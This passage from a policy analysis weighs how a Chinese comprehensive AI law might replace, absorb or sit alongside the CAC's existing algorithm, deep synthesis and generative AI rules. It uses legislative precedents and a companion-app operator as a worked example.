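Legislators could also mix these designs. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, recommended something close to a core law, with general provisions for all AI and specific ones for particular uses. They wanted the general provisions to fix several faults in the present system, including unclear goals and uncertainty about which body is in charge.

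### The legal steps for each option

Chinese laws usually end with the date they take effect and, if they replace anything, a list of what they repeal. The list normally consists of other laws, but it can include rules that rank below laws, as when the Value-Added Tax Law repealed the State Council's provisional regulations on the same tax. Legislators could therefore list the three AI rules in a replacement law. Alternatively, the departments that issued the rules could repeal them with an order that takes effect on the same day as the law.

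Repealing the three rules would be easier than rewriting them as law. Legislators would have to settle details that ministries now handle, such as which editing tools require consent from the person shown, and amend the law whenever one of those details became outdated. The CAC would also have to revise the labelling measures, which use the three rules to define their scope. Length would not be an obstacle, since the rules have 84 articles in total and the Zhejiang University draft has 99.

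A core law needs more steps but less detail. Legislators would state each common duty, name the department in charge and instruct it to write specific measures. The Legislation Law's usual one-year deadline for supporting rules would apply. A department that missed it would have to explain why to the NPC Standing Committee, but the Legislation Law sets no penalty for the delay.

Departments would also have to check their old rules against the new law. Article 116 of the Legislation Law requires the bodies that issued laws, regulations, rules and other normative documents to "clean up" (清理) their own texts by reviewing them and then keeping, amending or repealing each one. The old rules would remain in force until the departments finished.

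Penalties would change sooner. If the new law set a fine for failing to file, that fine would replace the one in the recommendation provisions as soon as the law took effect.

Legislators could leave a repeal clause out of a framework law. Departments would still have to look for conflicts, but would find few if the law contained only principles. Any penalties in the law would still apply just as directly.

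### Two laws that repealed others

The Foreign Investment Law shows how quickly China can replace an older system. Before 2020, three laws regulated foreign-invested companies according to their type. Article 42 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign Investment* (2019) repealed all three, let existing companies keep their legal form for five years, and left the details of the transition to the State Council.

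The Foreign Investment Law has only 42 articles, down from 170 in the commerce ministry's 2015 draft, according to NPC Observer's *Summary of China's New Foreign Investment Law* (2019), which presumes that legislators cut it to help trade talks with the United States. A short AI law could therefore still replace older rules. But the Foreign Investment Law could leave out company structure because the Company Law and the Partnership Enterprise Law already covered it. No existing law covers much of the detail in the AI rules, such as where to put a label on a cloned voice.

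Article 49 of the State Council's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Foreign Investment Law* (2019) abolished four older implementing texts and provided that any other pre-2020 provision on foreign investment would no longer apply if it conflicted with the new law or regulation. The State Council could use the same clause for AI without first finding every conflict, but companies would then have to find the conflicts themselves. They might also have little time to do so, since the State Council issued the 2019 regulation only six days before it took effect.

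The Foreign Investment Law had waited for years. According to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China*, it was a backup item in the annual plans for 2015 and 2016. After the Standing Committee received the bill in December 2018, the full NPC passed it within three months. An AI law could move as fast under similar political pressure, and that speed would favour a short text.

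The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, is a weaker parallel because judges had applied the nine laws it replaced, including those on contracts, property and marriage, for years or decades. The oldest of the three AI rules dates from 2022.

However, lower-level rules can outlive the law they were written for, as some did when the Civil Code replaced earlier laws. The Supreme People's Court reviewed 591 of its judicial interpretations and related documents before the code took effect. It repealed 116, amended 111 and kept the other 364 unchanged. The State Council's regulations on marriage registration also stayed in force for years after the Marriage Law was repealed. Even a replacement law for AI might therefore leave many technical documents in place, including the standard for security assessments.

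### A law that left ministry rules in place

The Personal Information Protection Law is the closest precedent, because it also concerns digital services, gives the CAC the leading role and came after ministry rules. The industry ministry had issued rules on the data of telecom and internet users in 2013, and the CAC had issued rules on children's data in 2019. When legislators passed the law in August 2021, they repealed neither set of rules. The final article, Article 74, contains only the law's effective date.

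In the Personal Information Protection Law, legislators put the shared principles into law and added much larger fines, while ministries continued to write the details. Article 24, for example, covers companies that use automated decisions to send people information or marketing. They must offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. Four months after the law took effect, the recommendation provisions required apps to let users switch off recommendations and delete the tags attached to them. An AI law could similarly set general duties on filing or labelling and leave the details to ministries.

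The main weakness of this approach is that detailed rules can take a long time to appear. Article 62 directs the CAC to coordinate special rules on facial recognition but sets no deadline. Those rules took effect in June 2025, more than three and a half years after the law did. Drafters of a core AI law could avoid this delay by writing a deadline into each instruction to a ministry.

The parallel is also imperfect because the older data rules had no filing register on the scale of the CAC's. An AI law would affect thousands of entries that companies, app stores and local officials already use. That makes the CAC less likely to scrap the system, but gives legislators more reason to address filing explicitly.

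### The environmental code of 2026

The NPC passed the Ecological and Environmental Code on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. The code has 1,242 articles. Work on it took two years and four months from its formal launch, according to a digest from Fujian's finance department.

Legislators did not treat all the older laws alike. Li Hongzhong (2026), a vice-chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, described three methods in *关于《中华人民共和国生态环境法典（草案）》的说明*:

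1. They moved ten laws, on subjects such as air, water and noise pollution, into the code and repealed them.
2. They took the main points from more than 20 others, including the Forest Law and the Energy Law, but left those laws in force.
3. Where China had no dedicated law, as on climate change, they wrote general principles and left room for later legislation.

Li also said that mature provisions officials were confident about went into the code, while matters that still needed experimentation could be covered by principles. By that standard, an AI law might contain full provisions on labelling and complaints channels, which companies already know, but only principles on AI agents. It would be a core law with some parts that resembled a framework law.

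The code also addresses inconsistent penalties, which are a problem in the AI rules too. Its drafters tried to give similar violations similar penalties and to provide a penalty for every prohibition and duty. Under the AI rules, the consequence of not filing depends on which rule officials apply. Legislators could fix this inconsistency with a single article.

The environmental code is a limited precedent for the content of an AI law. Li counted more than 30 environmental laws and over 100 administrative regulations behind it, whereas China has no dedicated AI law to codify. The code is better evidence of how the existing rules might be cleaned up.

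On 31 July 2026 the environment ministry repealed 176 normative documents, effective the day the code came into force. Enviliance's *China Repeals 176 Regulatory Documents Ahead of Eco-Environmental Code Implementation* (2026) reports that some conflicted with the code, while others had lost their parent law, had been superseded by new legislation or had served their purpose. The ministry added that the code would prevail if any of the ministry's other normative documents conflicted with it. Provinces also made changes, with Hunan revising 23 local regulations and repealing six. If China passed an AI law, cities such as Suzhou would have to check their new AI regulations in the same way.

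Much of this work removed documents that were no longer needed. Beijing's environment bureau (2026) proposed repealing 29 documents and explained why in *关于废止和修订部分规范性文件的通告*, a draft notice with an explanatory note. Twenty-three dealt with tasks that were already complete, and newer provisions covered or replaced another five. Only one was to be repealed because the code had abolished a filing duty. A long list of repeals after an AI law would therefore not necessarily mean that companies had fewer obligations.

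| Enactment | Final provisions | Time from passage to effect | What happened to lower instruments | Similarity to the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Investment Law | Repealed three laws; five-year transition | Nine and a half months | State Council abolished four; inconsistent provisions gave way | Moderate: several parallel regimes, but all based on laws |
| Civil Code | Repealed nine laws | Seven months | Supreme People's Court kept 364 of 591 documents unchanged | Weak: a long-established field |
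| Personal Information Protection Law | Effective date only | Ten weeks | Older ministry rules continued | Strong: same regulator and earlier ministry rules |
| Ecological and Environmental Code | Repealed ten laws; specific provisions in other laws still apply | Five months | Ministry repealed 176 normative documents; provinces revised their regulations | Moderate: useful mainly for the clean-up |

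The final provisions of these four enactments do not name any ministry rule. The lack of a repeal clause in an AI law would be weak evidence of whether the three AI rules remain in force, because the departments could still repeal them separately. The CAC's announcements in the weeks before the law took effect would be better evidence.

In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee promises a special review and concentrated clean-up of lower-level instruments related to the environmental code and other important laws, and says it will press departments harder to issue supporting rules. An AI law would probably get the same treatment, so the existing AI rules are likely to be reviewed, even if most of their content is kept.

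### What each option would do to filing

If legislators repealed the recommendation provisions without recreating their filing procedure, they would end algorithm filing altogether. That is improbable, given how much the CAC relies on it. The likelier effects are these:

| | Replacement law | Core law | Framework law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Clear, if legislators keep filing | Clear | Indirect, unless the law mentions filing |
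| Licence | Likely for some high-risk systems | Possible, if the law openly requires approval | Unlikely |
| The three procedures | Probably merged | Probably simplified when the CAC revises its rules | Separate unless the CAC acts |
| Limited to high-risk services | Likely | Possible | Only if the CAC decides to |
| Services already filed | Need a transition clause | Numbers probably stay valid until a major change | No change |

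**A basis in law.** A single article requiring providers of certain public AI services to file and to carry out a security assessment would settle whether the CAC may demand these steps. It would give filing the higher legal level that Zhi Zhenfeng called for in Legal Daily, and would allow larger fines. Article 37 of the Foreign Investment Law, for instance, sets a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for companies that fail to report investment information and ignore an order to correct this. The minimum equals the maximum fine for refusing to file an algorithm.

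But such an article would not settle whether the CAC may hold back a model that fails its tests. To settle that, legislators would have to list the grounds for refusal, and the filing would then in effect be a licence.

**An open licensing system** might benefit companies. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, officials normally have 20 working days to decide and can extend this by ten. They must give written reasons for refusing, and the applicant can challenge the decision. They may not change or withdraw a valid licence at will. Officials have no fixed deadline for handling a generative AI service filing, and a company's protection is less clear if they later change their minds.

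These benefits have limits. Time spent on testing and expert review does not count towards the 20 days, so approval of a difficult model could still take months. A general licence for chatbots would also be hard to reconcile with the official promise to support the industry. If legislators create a licence, they will probably confine it to a short list of dangerous systems. The Academy's model law took this approach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call it centralised and precautionary, in contrast to the more flexible, tiered system in the 2024 scholars' draft.

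Filing could also become lighter. The document that Beijing planned to repeal had required companies to file before sending non-hazardous waste out of the city for reuse. Under the environmental code, they submit the information through a national platform instead. The CAC could easily make a similar change to algorithm filing, because providers may already launch before filing and officials mainly check the paperwork. For generative AI services, the same change would mean giving up the tests before launch, and officials have said nothing to suggest that the CAC is ready to do that.

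Under a **merger**, the CAC could combine much of the paperwork without waiting for a law, since it oversees algorithm filing, generative AI service filing and registration. It has less power over procedures that belong to other bodies, such as the ethics review. Article 34 of the Foreign Investment Law is a useful model. It bars officials from asking companies to resubmit investment information that departments can get by sharing data with each other. A similar article in an AI law would bind the industry ministry as well as the CAC, and would address the complaints about repeated compliance work that companies made during the Zhejiang University study.

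**A narrower duty.** The CAC has narrowed a similar procedure before. The Personal Information Protection Law requires some companies to pass a CAC security assessment before they send personal data abroad. After businesses complained about the burden, the CAC exempted many smaller transfers in March 2024, including most transfers of non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. It did this by ministry rule, without needing to amend the law. It could set a similar threshold for filing, and already uses the number of users as one trigger for assessing AI companions.

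A threshold based on users would fit the CAC's concern with public opinion better than it would fit the expert drafts, which are based on the harm a system could do.

**Services already filed.** Legislators could not reasonably make more than 2,000 filed services and registered apps start the process again on the same day. Chinese laws generally do not apply retroactively, so legislators ordinarily could not punish a company for launching without a permit that did not yet exist. The company would still have to meet any continuing duties from the day the law took effect.

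The five-year transition that foreign-invested companies received would be too long for AI, since many developers replace their models within months. A closer precedent is the CAC's 2022 procedure for data exports, which gave companies six months to bring existing transfers into compliance.

The State Council also enforced the foreign investment transition without fines. From January 2025, the market regulator refused to process other registration changes for companies that had not adapted their legal form. The CAC could similarly accept old filing numbers until a provider reported a significant change to its model, and then require a new filing. Most active services would go through the new procedure fairly soon, and the CAC would not have to review them all at once.

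### What would change for the companion app

The small Guangzhou company with the companion app now registers its chat feature, files two algorithms and prepares security assessments under separate rules.

Under a framework law, the CAC would keep doing all this. The main change might be in the preamble of the measures on human-like services. The draft it published in December 2025 cited eight laws and regulations as its basis, from the Civil Code to the State Council's rules on protecting minors online. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026) explained in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the CAC had to borrow from other laws because China had none specifically on AI. A framework law would give it a more suitable basis to cite.

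A core law could save the company considerable work if the CAC used it to combine the procedures. The company might open one account, enter the model's filing number, describe the feed and the chat feature, and complete an extra section on emotional dependence. It would upload its keyword list and test questions once. It would still have to label output, protect minors and intervene when a user was in danger, but the general duties might be in the law and the exact steps in revised measures.

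The company would also face greater legal risk. Legislators could set a fine for missing filings large enough to ruin a small business, even if officials rarely imposed it. The operator's contract with the model developer might also be less secure, since breaching a law can void a contract more easily than breaching a ministry rule. If the law banned the supply of unfiled models for public use, the operator would want proof of filing before it signed.

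A replacement law has the least predictable effect because it depends on how the drafters classify AI companions. If companions were on a high-risk list, the operator would need a permit and, without a transition clause, could lose months of income. If they were left off, the operator might only have to file a report. Under the Zhejiang University draft, officials would consider how vulnerable the affected people are, so an app popular with lonely teenagers could get a high risk grade even though its technology is ordinary.

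The operator could rely on an AI law even before the CAC amended its measures. Under Article 2 of the December 2025 draft, any different provision in a law or administrative regulation would prevail. The general ranking of Chinese legal instruments leads to the same result.

### Which option the evidence favours

If China passes a comprehensive AI law in the next few years, there is roughly a 55 percent chance that it will be a core law, a 35 percent chance that it will be a framework law and a 10 percent chance that it will replace the existing rules outright. These figures are judgements and do not come from a model or survey.

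The evidence against outright replacement is fairly strong. In November, officials were still promising specialised legislation alongside the general law, Caixin reported. The closest precedent, the Personal Information Protection Law, left ministry rules in force. Zhong also reports an initial consensus among scholars that China cannot expect to pass one all-embracing AI law in a single step.

Choosing between a core law and a framework law is harder, because both fit the official promises. The main argument for a core law is that, under the present rules, ministries cannot create licences or set large fines, and the CAC cannot require other departments to accept its filings. Officials have also promised to sum up their experience of AI governance, and they have the most experience with filing, so it would be odd for a comprehensive law not to mention it.

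Still, a framework law would be easier to agree on. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures, and each could accept a statement of principles more readily than a new division of powers. The experts Zhong interviewed raised the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, but hard to control by the time they are clear. A framework law is one response, because it establishes who may act and leaves the details until later. It would also preserve what Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write targeted rules as risks emerge.

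A framework law might accomplish very little. China already has a short statement of principles in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, yet companies still face the same overlapping procedures. A framework law would be more likely if the State Council first gave filing a firm basis in its revised internet information measures, because that would solve the most urgent legal problem outside the AI law.

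Supporters of a replacement law can point out that the three AI rules are much easier to remove than the laws repealed in earlier reforms, because the rules are short and recent and departments can repeal them without a vote in the legislature. A single law could also use the same definition of a provider throughout. According to Zhong's article, risks that cross fields can go unaddressed when each department legislates for its own field. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law told Zhong that legislation should govern the whole chain from data to algorithms to content, which the three rules now divide between them.

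This argument explains why replacement would be useful, but not how seven or more departments would agree on every detail at once. Much of the benefit could be achieved in two stages. Legislators would first pass a core law, and the CAC and its partners would then merge the recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI rules into one set of measures under it. The three separate rules would no longer exist, but companies would still file with the CAC and find most of their duties in a ministry rule.
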